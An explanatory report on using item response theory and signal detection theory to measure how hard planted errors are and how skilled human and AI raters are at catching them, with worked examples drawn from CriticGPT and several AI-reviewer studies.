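# Measuring the difficulty of planted errors and the skill of raters with item response theory

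## What does a raw catch rate leave out?

Item response theory is a family of statistical models for tests. Each model calculates the chance that a person answers a question correctly from the person's ability and the question's difficulty, which are measured on the same scale. Test makers use the theory to assemble exams and to compare candidates who took different versions of the same exam. Researchers can also use it to study how well people and AI models notice mistakes, because mistakes vary in difficulty and reviewers vary in skill, just as questions and test takers do.

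This report is about mistakes in the output of AI systems, such as a computer program, a summary or a review of a scientific paper. Nobody knows how many mistakes ordinary output contains, so a reviewer who finds ten may have found all of them or ten out of a hundred. Researchers therefore add mistakes of their own and count how many the reviewers find.

### The planted-error design

A researcher creates a planted error by introducing a known flaw into an acceptable output, such as a wrong condition in a program or a missing sentence in a methods section. A rater, who may be a person or a model, is instructed to look for problems in the document and writes down what they find. An attempt is a catch if the rater correctly reports the planted error, and the catch rate is the share of attempts that are catches. An item, the test makers' word for a question, consists of one planted error, the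 document it sits in, and the instructions to the rater. In essay marking, raters grade somebody else's work, but here the rater is the one taking the test.

The results go into a table with one row per rater and one column per planted error. A cell holds 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss, and is empty if the rater wasn't given the document containing that error. Someone has to judge whether a rater's comment matches the planted error, since raters describe problems in their own words and may complain about something else in the same document. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had a language model judge whether each system's comments matched them, with spot checks by hand. Mistakes in that matching make the catch rate inaccurate. Most designs also need clean controls, which are documents with no planted error, because a rater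 who flags everything will also catch every planted error.

### OpenAI's CriticGPT study

OpenAI used this design to test CriticGPT, a model it had trained to point out problems in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. For each bug, the contractor wrote an explanation as if they had found it in a code review, and that explanation later served as the answer key.

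The contractors could also use a model critic. Their instructions asked them to check that the critic missed each new bug in at least one of three separate attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but working against the critic made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the research team and the models.

Suppose the critic catches a certain bug in 90% of its samples, and the samples are independent. It catches the bug three times in a row with probability 0.9³, or 73%, so the bug passes the check 27% of the time. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes seven times out of eight, and one that it never catches always passes. The rule removes errors that are too easy for the critic, but it doesn't limit how hard the remaining errors can be.

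Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. They came from the pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. They still caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT or an ordinary ChatGPT model prompted to write a critique. McAleese and colleagues add that one could surely find people who would beat the models, but these contractors represented OpenAI's actual workforce.

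They give three reasons for the gap, in order of importance: the contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. The first two reasons concern the raters and the third concerns the errors, and we can't tell from the two catch rates alone how much each contributed. The third reason explains the gap only if the bugs were harder for the contractors than for the models, because difficulty that is equal for everyone lowers both groups' rates without putting one behind the other. That is a claim about how particular errors interact with particular raters.

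The study used a second set of bugs, which ChatGPT had made on its own and a contractor had noticed while rating its answers. These bugs were more natural than the inserted ones, but easier for people to catch and less severe on average. McAleese and colleagues explain that a person had already caught each of them once. Bugs that nobody noticed never entered the set. The inserted bugs were selected in the opposite way, since the contractors had tried to get them past a critic.

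Planted errors can also be easier to catch than the errors a model makes on its own. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) covers a system that turns plain-language questions into database queries and withholds doubtful answers. The experimenters planted eight kinds of error, sixty of each, in answers known to be correct. The checks that used a language model as judge withheld 70 to 90% of the planted errors, although the system also withheld at least a third of the untouched answers. The system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced on its own. The planted errors came from the same checklist that the checks covered, so the checks could be expected to do well on them. In both studies the catch rate depended heavily on where the errors came from.

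The mix of errors within one set matters in the same way. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors overall. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. The same experts would have had a higher catch rate if the set had contained more large errors.

Reviewing by models has since become routine. In her talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Maja Trębacz (2025), who worked on CriticGPT, said that a model now reviews every internal pull request (a proposed change to shared code) at OpenAI. Anyone comparing such a reviewer with last year's model, or with a person, will probably have catch rates from different sets of errors.

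### Hard errors or weak raters

Suppose four raters work through ten planted errors, E1 to E10. Raters C and D see all ten, rater A sees only the first five, and rater B sees only the last five.

| Rater | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 | E6 | E7 | E8 | E9 | E10 | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | – | – | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| B | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 5 (40%) |
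| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 of 10 (50%) |

Raters A and B both have a catch rate of 40%, but the rows for C and D show that A's errors were easier. C and D together made nine catches in ten attempts on the first five errors, so A's 40% on those errors points to a weak rater. On the last five they made three catches in ten attempts, so B's 40%, which is slightly better, points to hard errors.

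Raw rates can also put two people in the wrong order. If A had caught one more error, A would have a rate of 60% to B's 40%, and a ranking by raw rate would place A first. But A would still be behind both C and D on the errors all three had seen, while B would still be level with C and ahead of D on the other half.

Without the rows for C and D, the table would hold only two raters and two separate sets of errors, and no calculation could show which 40% was better. Comparing raters who saw different errors requires some overlap or outside knowledge about the errors, such as that the researcher assigned them at random from one large pool. Even with random assignment, chance would play a large part when each rater sees only five errors.

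Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated systems with known abilities on items with known difficulties, left some cells of the results table empty, and compared the ranking by average score with the true ranking. In one scenario a mediocre drug, tried only in hospitals with mild cases, ranked sixth of ten by its average although it was truly ninth. In the worst of the four scenarios, with a third of the cells empty and a wide spread of difficulties, the rank correlation between averages and truth fell to 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. A fitted item response model recovered the order perfectly. That result should be discounted somewhat, because Kang generated the data from the same kind of model, and real raters' data may not fit that model. This problem affects the finding about averages less. Kang also chose the gaps deliberately, so that some weak systems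 met only easy items and some strong ones only hard items.

When every system was tested on every item, the averages gave the correct order too. A study in which all raters see all errors can therefore often rank its own raters by raw catch rates. But those rates can't be compared with rates from a study that used different errors. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) states that if the assumptions of item response theory hold, its estimates of ability are comparable even between people who answered different items or different numbers of items. These assumptions include that the chance of success always rises with ability and that, at a given ability, success on one item is independent of success on another.

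### Floors, ceilings and log-odds

Six of the ten errors in the invented table are of no use for comparing the raters who saw them. Everyone who saw E1, E3 and E9 caught them, and nobody caught E7, E8 or E10. A catch rate is at the ceiling when it is too close to one to show real differences, and at the floor when it is too close to zero.

Both happened to Litvak. The first planted errors were so basic that the AI systems caught nearly all of them, and it took several rounds to write harder ones, partly by deleting text from the papers instead of inserting mistakes. On the final set, the eleven systems caught between 30 and 71 of the 100 errors, a range wide enough to show differences between them. No system caught seven of the errors, all of them omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged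 the omission. These seven errors lower every system's score equally, so they don't affect the ranking, but they point to a kind of error that all the systems overlook.

The problem begins well before a catch rate reaches 0% or 100%, and it is usually described in log-odds. If *p* is the chance of a catch, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in logits. A catch rate of 50% means even odds and a log-odds of 0. Higher rates give positive values and lower rates give negative ones, without limit in either direction. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so if every rater catches an error, a researcher learns only that it is too easy for its difficulty to be measured with those raters.

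Suppose that some training improves every rater by 0.5 logits, which multiplies the odds of a catch by about 1.65. What happens to the catch rate depends on where it started:

| Catch rate before | Log-odds before | Catch rate after a gain of 0.5 logits | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.94 | 8% | 3 |
| 20% | −1.39 | 29% | 9 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 62% | 12 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 87% | 7 |
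| 95% | 2.94 | 97% | 2 |

A researcher who tested the training on moderately hard errors would report a 12-point rise, while one who tested it on easy errors would report a 2-point rise and might well conclude that the training hardly works. The improvement in log-odds is the same in both cases.

The small rise is also much harder to detect. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an experimenter who wants an 80% chance of finding this gain at the 5% significance level needs about 250 attempts in each group if the starting rate is 50%, and close to 1,700 if it is 95%. These figures are rough because the formula treats all attempts as independent, which several attempts by one rater are not, but the difference between them is too large for this to change the conclusion.

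The logit scale is useful for separating the size of an improvement from the difficulty of the errors that happened to be in the test. Item response theory uses this scale, and in its simplest form, the log-odds of a catch are the rater's ability minus the error's difficulty. Log-odds don't show which improvement matters more in practice, though. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 97% cuts missed errors by more than a third, while raising it from 50% to 62% cuts them by about a quarter, so someone affected by the misses may care more about the first.

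Item response theory comes from educational testing. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, trace it to independent work in the United States and Denmark. In the United States, Frederic Lord published the first full models in 1952, and Allan Birnbaum gave them their present logistic form in Air Force reports in the late 1950s and in four book chapters in 1968. In Denmark, Georg Rasch began work on his own model in 1952 while analysing data from a military exam, and published it in a book in 1960.

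## How does the model separate a hard error from a weak rater?

The model that Rasch published has one number for each rater and one for each planted error. The rater's number is the ability, θ (the Greek letter theta), and the error's number is the difficulty, *b*. Both are in logits, and in symbols the model's rule for the log-odds of a catch is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = θ − *b*

Solving this for *p* gives the chance of a catch:

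P(catch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*)))

Here exp(*x*) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. If a rater's ability equals the error's difficulty, the difference is zero and the rater has a 50% chance of catching the error. The chance rises to 73% for a rater one logit above the difficulty and 88% for a rater two logits above it. It falls to 27% for a rater one logit below and 12% for a rater two logits below.

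A catch rate of 40% puts the rater 0.4 logits below the error's difficulty, but it doesn't show where either is on the scale. Estimating their positions takes the rest of the results table, because the model gives each rater the same ability for every error and each error the same difficulty for every rater. If twenty raters review thirty errors, the model fits six hundred catches and misses with fifty numbers. It can separate a weak rater from a hard error because lower ability reduces the expected catch rate across the rater's whole row, while higher difficulty reduces it down the error's whole column.

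### Difficulty and discrimination

In the Rasch model, every error separates strong raters from weak ones equally sharply. Birnbaum's version, the two-parameter logistic model or 2PL, drops that restriction. It gives each error a second number, the discrimination *a*, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty:

P(catch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The Rasch model is the special case in which *a* is 1 for every error. For each error, the catch rate plotted against ability is an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0% to near 100% and passes 50% where θ equals *b*. A larger *b* moves the curve to the right, so a rater needs more ability to have the same chance of catching the error. A larger *a* makes the curve steeper. The slope at the 50% point is *a*/4 per logit, so if *a* is 1, an extra tenth of a logit of ability raises the catch rate by about 2.5 percentage points.

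The examples from here on use three invented errors in computer programs, which are unrelated to raters A to D in the earlier table. Error A is a total printed under the wrong heading. Error B is a loop that skips the last row of the data. Error C is a calculation that goes wrong only when two customers have the same name. Suppose that a typical crowd rater, who does short tasks online without special training, has an ability of −0.8, and a typical expert has an ability of +0.8.

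| Error | *b* | *a* | Rater at θ = −2 | Typical crowd rater (θ = −0.8) | Rater at θ = 0 | Typical expert (θ = 0.8) | Rater at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | 1.0 | 38% | 67% | 82% | 91% | 97% |
| B | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2% | 14% | 41% | 75% | 96% |
| C | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4% | 10% | 17% | 28% | 50% |

The crowd rater's ability minus the difficulty of error B is −1.0. Multiplying by the discrimination, 1.8, gives −1.8, so the rater's chance of catching the error is 1/(1 + exp(1.8)), or 14%. For the expert, the difference is 0.6, the product is 1.08 and the chance is 75%.

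Experts and crowd raters are 1.6 logits apart in skill throughout, but the gap between their catch rates is 24 percentage points on error A, about 60 on error B and 18 on error C. A researcher who planted only error B would report that experts catch five times as many errors as crowd raters, while planting only error A would lead to a report that they catch about a third more. Error B shows the difference best because its difficulty lies between the two groups' skill levels and its curve is steep. Error C has a flat curve, which can happen when a catch depends partly on something other than general skill, such as whether the rater has seen the same problem before.

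For a human rater, a figure such as 67% is best read as the share of people with that ability who would catch the error, because a person's second review of the same program is influenced by the first. A model can review the program many times without remembering earlier reviews, and a particular model may catch error A almost every time or almost never, even if 67% is right on average for models of its ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) still fits the 2PL to the results of 24 language models on tasks that included checking proofs.

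### From catches back to ability

A researcher who knows the difficulty and discrimination of each error can use them to estimate a new rater's ability. For example, a typical crowd rater catches error A and misses B and C with probability 0.668 × 0.858 × 0.904, or 52%. A typical expert does so with probability 0.909 × 0.254 × 0.723, or 17%, so this result is about three times as likely from the crowd rater. The researcher can repeat the calculation for every other ability and choose the one that makes the observed result most likely. This maximum-likelihood estimate is −0.8 for a rater who catches only A.

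Three errors allow eight possible results:

| Errors caught | Sum of their discriminations | Share of typical crowd raters | Share of typical experts | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26% | 2% | No finite value |
| C | 0.8 | 3% | 1% | −1.1 |
| A | 1.0 | 52% | 17% | −0.8 |
| B | 1.8 | 4% | 5% | 0.1 |
| A and C | 1.8 | 6% | 6% | 0.1 |
| B and C | 2.6 | Under 1% | 2% | 1.0 |
| A and B | 2.8 | 9% | 49% | 1.3 |
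| A, B and C | 3.6 | 1% | 19% | No finite value |

The rater's catches affect the skill estimate only through the sum of their discriminations, which are in the second column. Catching error B alone counts as much as catching both A and C, because 1.8 equals 1.0 plus 0.8. The difficulty of the caught errors doesn't enter the sum, so catching the very hard error C counts for less than catching the easy error A, which has a higher discrimination. If a rater catches a hard error but misses an easy one, both results are surprising, and they are evidence for opposite conclusions about the rater's skill. Difficulty still affects the estimate through the whole set of errors the rater saw, because the same sum gives a higher estimate if the errors in the set were harder.

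Raters who catch everything or nothing have no finite estimate, for the same reason that a catch rate of 100% or 0% has no finite log-odds. Even the finite estimates are very uncertain with so few planted errors. The standard error at θ = −0.8 is about 1.2 logits, three-quarters of the distance between the typical crowd rater and the typical expert. One crowd rater in eleven or twelve would catch A and B but miss C, and so would look better than the typical expert.

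### Why a total is enough in the Rasch model

If every discrimination is 1, the sum in the table is the number of catches. Two raters who saw the same errors and caught the same number then have the same estimated ability, whichever errors they caught. If the three errors kept their difficulties but all had a discrimination of 1, a rater who caught any one of them would have an estimated ability of −0.8, and a rater who caught any two would have an estimated ability of 1.2. The total is then a sufficient statistic for ability, which means that the pattern of catches adds no information about ability once the total is known.

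The same property lets a researcher compare two errors without knowing how good the raters were. Consider only the raters who caught exactly one of two errors, *i* and *j*. Under the Rasch model, the odds that it was *i* are

exp(θ − *b*ᵢ) / exp(θ − *b*ⱼ) = exp(*b*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ)

If we divide the probability that a rater catches only the easier of two errors by the probability that they catch only the harder one, the rater's ability cancels. Suppose the difficulties are 0 and 1. A rater with ability θ = −1 catches only the easier error 24% of the time and only the harder one 9% of the time. For a rater with θ = 1, the figures are 37% and 13%. The ratio is 2.7 for both raters when calculated from the unrounded percentages.

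Suppose 90 raters catch exactly one of two errors, and 66 of them catch the first. The odds are 66 to 24, or 2.75. The natural logarithm of 2.75 is 1.01, so the second error is about one logit harder. Raters who catch both errors or neither give no information about the difference. Under the Rasch model, these odds don't depend on the raters' skill, so a pilot with experts and a pilot with crowd raters should find the same difference, apart from chance, as long as the model holds for both groups.

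In the 2PL, a rater's ability cancels out of the comparison between two errors only if the errors have the same discrimination. Among typical crowd raters who catch exactly one of errors A and B, those who catch A outnumber those who catch B by 12 to 1. Among typical experts the ratio is 3.4 to 1. The apparent gap in difficulty between A and B therefore depends on who took part in the pilot.

Rasch used the term "specific objectivity" for comparisons that don't depend on who or what else took part. *Evaluating the Quality of Ratings in Writing Assessment* (Wind, 2012) quotes his parody of a measurement that lacks it, in which the heights of some books on a shelf affect a comparison between the volumes of a glass and a bottle.

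### Where zero lies

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them the same, and so the catch rates too. The data therefore can't determine where zero lies. In the 2PL they can't determine the size of the unit either, because doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving all discriminations also leaves the catch rates the same. Error B would then have a difficulty of 0.4 and a discrimination of 0.9, the typical crowd rater would have an ability of −1.6, and 0.9 × (−1.6 − 0.4) is still −1.8.

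Researchers settle both questions by convention. 2PL users commonly set the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Rasch analysts usually set the average difficulty to 0, and they have already fixed the unit by setting every discrimination to 1. Researchers can also tie zero to one person. Eckes (2020), in *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment*, studied how severely people marked answers in a German language test. He set the severity of an expert marker to zero, so a positive value meant a marker was more severe than the expert. In the running example, zero lies halfway between the typical crowd rater and the typical expert.

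Because of these conventions, a difficulty of 0.2 in one study is not the same as 0.2 in another. Suppose one team pilots error B on crowd raters, another pilots it on experts, and each sets the average ability of its own raters to zero. If both use the same unit, the first team will report a difficulty of 1.0 and the second −0.6, although the error is the same. The teams could put their figures on one scale if their pilots shared some raters or had some errors whose difficulty was the same for both groups. Some programs also multiply the discrimination by 1.7 inside the formula, which brings the curve close to one based on the normal distribution. The discriminations they report are smaller by that factor, so a reader has to know which formula a study used before comparing its values with others.

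### The rater as the test-taker

Most of the published work on item response models for raters concerns a different problem. When people mark essays or spoken answers, a student's result depends partly on who marked it, and test makers want to correct for that. A standard tool is the facets model, which psychometrician John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989. Wang, Wu and Qiu (2025), in *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment*, give its form for marks of pass or fail:

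log-odds of a pass = student's ability − difficulty of the task − rater's severity

Here θ is the student's ability, and the rater works like another test question, since a severe rater lowers every student's chance of passing just as a hard question does. In a planted-error study, θ is the rater's skill, because the study doesn't measure the document's author. Wang, Wu and Qiu also discuss an extended model in which each rater has a slope, or discrimination, that describes how sharply the rater distinguishes strong students from weak ones, whereas in a planted-error study each error has a slope.

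A marker's severity and skill are different things. A marker who gives everyone one point too few is severe and one who gives everyone one point too many is lenient, but both are usually wrong by the same amount. Wind measured the severity and accuracy of 20 raters who each marked 365 essays from a school writing test in Georgia, and found no significant correlation between the two. That result is weak evidence on its own, because there were only 20 raters and a correlation could miss a real link if raters at both extremes were inaccurate. Eckes analysed the same nine markers twice, once for severity and once for agreement with the expert, and found that they differed on both measures, although their accuracy was high overall.

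Measuring raters by their agreement with an expert is the closest classical precedent for fitting an item response model to planted errors. George Engelhard proposed it as the rater accuracy model. Engelhard (1996), in *Evaluating Rater Accuracy in Performance Assessments*, compared the ratings of 20 raters on 373 essays with those of an expert panel. The method in its simplest form gives a rating 1 if it matches the experts' rating and 0 if it doesn't, and then applies the Rasch model with the rater in the test-taker's place:

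log-odds of an accurate rating = rater's accuracy − difficulty of rating the essay accurately

This is the equation at the start of the section, with an accurate rating in place of a catch. Engelhard found that the raters differed significantly in accuracy and that some essays were easier to rate accurately than others.

*Rater effects* (Eckes, 2018) introduces a set of papers that includes a fuller worked example by Engelhard, Jue Wang and Stefanie Wind. Twenty trained raters each rated the same 100 essays by seventh-grade students, giving each essay one rating for ideas and organisation and another for language. Three experts supplied the correct ratings. The weakest rater was accurate on 55% of their 200 ratings (0.25 logits), and the strongest on 70% (1.02 logits).

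The model has an extra term for the aspect of writing being judged. Its difficulty was 0.44 for ideas and organisation and −0.44 for language, with the average essay at zero. The average rater's skill was 0.63. For an average essay, the model implies that this rater has an accuracy of 55% on ideas (0.63 − 0.44) and 74% on language (0.63 + 0.44). The raters' actual accuracy across all the essays was 54% on ideas and 72% on language.

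Measurement error accounts for roughly half of the variance in the twenty rater estimates, even with 200 judgments per rater. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.22 logits, and each had a standard error of about 0.16. The essays varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.76. Engelhard, Wang and Wind chose trained raters from one pool, so a study that mixes crowd raters with experts should find larger differences between raters.

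Unlike an expert's rating, a planted error gives a correct answer that doesn't depend on an expert's judgment of quality, because the researcher put the error there. A miss is also a mistake in only one direction, whereas an inaccurate rating may be too high or too low. *Evaluating Rater Accuracy in Rater-Mediated Assessments Using an Unfolding Model* (Wang, Engelhard and Wolfe, 2015) uses a model that separates those two kinds of inaccurate rating. Clean controls separately measure false alarms, the opposite of misses.

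### One skill and independent catches

Giving each rater a single θ assumes that one underlying skill accounts for all the catches, which is often doubtful for planted errors. One programmer may be good at spotting security holes and another at spotting statistical mistakes. If many of the planted errors involve a Python library that some raters don't know, a problem OpenAI's contractors had, the raters who know it will appear to be better reviewers in general. Their estimated ability is then a blend of several skills, in proportions that depend on which errors were planted.

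The essay data show some signs of this problem. Engelhard, Wang and Wind estimated each rater's accuracy separately for the two aspects of writing. One rater's accuracy was 0.09 logits for ideas and 0.98 for language, while another's was 1.15 and 0.47. The difference between the two aspects was statistically significant for three of the twenty raters, but about one would be expected by chance, so the evidence is modest. Engelhard also gave a small example in which the ranking of the raters could change with the choice of essays.

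The model also assumes that, once a rater's ability is known, whether they catch one error is independent of whether they catch another. Catches can still be related across a group of raters with different abilities. Suppose half of the raters are typical crowd raters and half are typical experts. Of those who catch error A, 49% also catch error B, compared with 27% of those who miss error A. This difference exists only because a rater who catches A is more likely to be an expert. Among the crowd raters alone, 14% catch error B whether or not they caught error A, and among the experts alone, 75% do.

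Two errors in the same document can easily break the independence assumption. A rater who stops reading halfway will miss every error in the second half, and a rater who finds one mistake may look harder for others. In an extreme case, a rater has a 50% chance of reading an appendix, and anyone who reads it finds both errors there. The rater then catches both errors 50% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the catches were independent. The model would count the two catches as two pieces of evidence about the rater when there was only one. Raters who discuss the documents with each other cause a similar problem.

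Finally, the formulas assume that the chance of catching an error rises with ability, approaching zero for very weak raters and one for very strong ones. This may not hold in practice, because a strong rater who is tired or careless may miss even an easy error, and a weak one may catch a hard error by flagging everything.

### Whether to drop errors that don't fit

In practice, planted errors differ in discrimination. Advocates of the Rasch model and users of the 2PL disagree about how researchers should handle this.

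Rasch advocates treat the model as a requirement for measurement. They think a researcher should repair a test that violates it, just as one would repair a scale that ranked two objects differently depending on what else had been weighed that day. Wind lists five requirements from this tradition, one of which is that every person must have a better chance on an easier item than on a harder one. Errors B and C in the running example violate it. Their curves cross at an ability of −1.24, so B is the easier error for raters above that point and the harder one for raters below it. The curves of A and B also cross, at about 2.3. In the 2PL, then, which of two errors is harder may depend on the rater's ability. A Rasch analyst would try to find out why the curves differ, then rewrite or remove the errors responsible.

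Users of the 2PL treat the model as a description of the data, and they point out that assuming equal slopes can make that description badly wrong. The experts in the running example are 1.6 logits above the crowd raters. If every error had a discrimination of 1, the experts' log-odds of catching error B would be 1.6 higher than the crowd raters' −1.8, which gives a catch rate of 45%. The actual rate is 75%. Removing error B because it doesn't fit would also discard the error that best separates the two groups.

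Rasch advocates reply that no real data fit any model perfectly, so the question is whether the fit is good enough for the purpose. They add that a steep curve may reflect something other than general reviewing skill. If the experts had all taken a course on loops, error B would separate them sharply from the crowd raters partly because of the course. The 2PL also has a fairness problem, because it gives a rater who caught only error B the same ability as a rater who caught both A and C. The second rater may reasonably object, especially if the discriminations come from a small pilot and are uncertain.

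Crossing curves matter less than the dispute suggests, at least in this example. Raters catch only 7% of either error where B and C cross, and 98% of either where A and B cross. The different slopes matter mainly between those points, where they change the size of the gap between groups.

Removing errors also changes what the set represents. In Litvak's study, the seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. If omissions tend to have flat curves, because even skilled raters rarely look for missing text, a researcher who removes poorly fitting errors will remove many of them. The remaining set may rank the raters well, but their scores on it will overstate how many flaws they would catch in ordinary documents, where omissions also occur.

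## What if a rater guesses, or flags everything?

If the results table contains only planted errors, a rater who reports a problem in every document gets a row of 1s, and so a higher estimated ability than anyone else, even without reading the documents. A rater who flags nine documents in ten at random would appear to have an ability of 1.4 on errors like the loop that skips the last row (error B), compared with 0.8 for the typical expert.

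Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found a rater that flagged almost every answer. They tested how well language models check whether the document cited in an answer is still in force. The documents were technical standards for the internet, whose publisher records which standard has replaced which. For each of 48 replaced standards, they wrote a wrong answer that cites the old standard, and a correct answer that cites it in reply to a question about a date when it was still in force. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, caught 42 of the wrong answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 37. But Claude flagged 3 of the correct answers, while Qwen flagged 43, objecting to almost any old citation whatever the date in the question.

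### Clean controls and a second number for each rater

The correct answers in that test are clean controls. They let a researcher give each rater a second number, τ (the Greek letter tau), for how readily the rater flags a document that has nothing wrong with it. A flag here is any report of a problem, right or wrong. The model has two lines:

log-odds of a flag on a clean document = τ

log-odds of a flag on a document with a planted error = τ + θ − *b*

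The ability θ now measures how much more often the rater flags a document because it contains the error. Qwen's log-odds of a flag were 2.15 on the correct answers and 1.95 on the wrong ones, so θ − *b* is about −0.2 for a wrong answer of average difficulty. Claude's were −2.71 and 1.21, which gives 3.9. Qwen would be 0.7 logits ahead of Claude on the wrong answers alone, but it is about 4 logits behind when the correct answers are included as controls.

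Without clean documents as controls, the data determine only the sum τ + θ, so we can't distinguish a rater who is good at spotting errors from one who flags a lot. Adding controls also changes the meaning of difficulty. With them, *b* is the ability at which an error doesn't change how likely the rater is to flag the document, whereas without them it is the ability that gives a 50% chance of catching the error. For example, a rater who flags 10% of clean documents has a τ of −2.2, and has a 50% chance of catching an error only when θ is 2.2 logits above *b*. Difficulties from fits with and without controls therefore can't go into one table without conversion.

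The estimate of τ becomes more precise as the rater sees more controls. If a rater flags about 10% of clean documents, the standard error of τ is about 0.75 logits with 20 controls and 0.37 with 80, and this uncertainty carries over to θ. If a rater raises no false alarms, τ has no finite estimate.

The kind of control matters too. Shah and colleagues also used decoys, which are correct answers citing an old standard that a newer one had amended but not replaced. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the 48 control answers about an earlier date but 8 of the 48 decoys, so without the decoys it would have looked more careful than it was. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by showing some raters a document with the error and other raters the same document without it.

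Clean documents may also contain real errors that nobody planted. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) covers judges that check answers against source passages. Its automatic scoring counted a flag as a false alarm if the answer had avoided the one false claim that the researchers were trying to induce. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none of them. In 22 cases the judge had found a different error in the answer, two were labelling mistakes and one was unclear. Scoring of this kind makes the most careful raters appear to flag too much.

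The remedy is to have someone read the flags that raters raise on controls. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers assessed 15 clean papers in each of two fields, and a panel judged every flag. For most systems, fewer than 10% of flags were clearly false. That share differs from the chance of flagging a clean document. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 9 false flags on the machine-learning papers instead of 12, but its total number of flags fell from 131 to 69, so the share of false flags rose from 9% to 13%.

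### Signal detection theory

Psychologists faced the same problem when they asked people whether a faint stimulus was present, and they solved it with signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* summarises. Each trial gives the observer evidence that varies at random and is stronger on average when the stimulus is there. The observer says yes if the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Observers can move the criterion, for instance when false alarms are penalised more heavily, but moving it doesn't change how well they can distinguish trials with the stimulus from trials without it.

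The theory measures that second quantity by d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the average evidence with and without the stimulus, in standard deviations. In the simplest version it is

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* applies the theory to people who judge whether arguments are valid, which is close to reviewing. A more conservative criterion there means fewer false alarms and also fewer hits.

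The model with τ is signal detection theory with a logistic curve instead of a normal one. The difference θ − *b* corresponds to d′, and −τ corresponds to the criterion. Item response theory adds a separate difficulty for each error, whereas d′ in its simplest form treats all errors alike.

In the teaching-video study in *EduPanel*, twelve experts rated how much they agreed with each of an AI system's scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. The experimenters had replaced 26 of the scores with ones that were at least two points off, and used 80 correct scores as controls. A rating of 2 or lower counted as a flag. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores.

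Since *z*(0.44) is −0.15 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13. The experts' criterion was 1.28 standard deviations above the average evidence for a correct score. This is slightly higher than the average for a planted error, so they missed more than half of the planted errors. On the logit scale, the distance between the two rates is 1.96. Dividing by 1.7, the usual factor for converting between the logistic and normal curves, gives 1.15, nearly the same as d′.

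The experimenters also report an AUC of 0.77, which is the chance that a randomly chosen planted error received lower agreement than a randomly chosen correct score. Pure guessing would give 0.5, and a d′ of 1.13 predicts an AUC of 0.79. The AUC uses the whole rating scale, while the catch rate depends on where the scale is cut. Selker, van den Bergh and colleagues (2019) note in *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* that a detection model for ratings has to estimate the thresholds between rating categories. A five-point scale has four thresholds, and the cut at 2 uses one of them.

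A single d′ also hides the differences between errors. Combining *EduPanel*'s catch rates for different kinds of error with the 10% false-alarm rate gives:

| Planted errors | Catch rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Two points off | 29% | 0.73 |
| Three points off | 41% | 1.05 |
| Four points off | 55% | 1.41 |
| Score too harsh | 40% | 1.03 |
| Score too generous | 51% | 1.31 |

The experts were about twice as sensitive to the largest errors as to the smallest, so a single d′ depends on the mix of errors just as the raw catch rate does.

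Averaging over raters who have different criteria can also understate their skill. Suppose every expert has a d′ of 1.5, but half of them flag freely (84% of planted errors and 31% of correct scores) and half flag rarely (16% and under 1%). The average rates are 50% and 16%, which give a d′ of only 1.0. *EduPanel* includes the experts' individual ratings, so anyone could fit a separate τ and θ for each of the twelve. Its correct answers are less certain than those in most planted-error studies, because one researcher settled them after seeing the AI's comments, and a score up to one point off still counted as correct.

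### What counts as a catch

In *EduPanel*, each score was on screen with a scale beside it, so the experts didn't have to search for the error. A rater who writes a free review can be right to different degrees. They may say only that something is wrong with the program, point to the right loop, or explain that the loop skips the last row.

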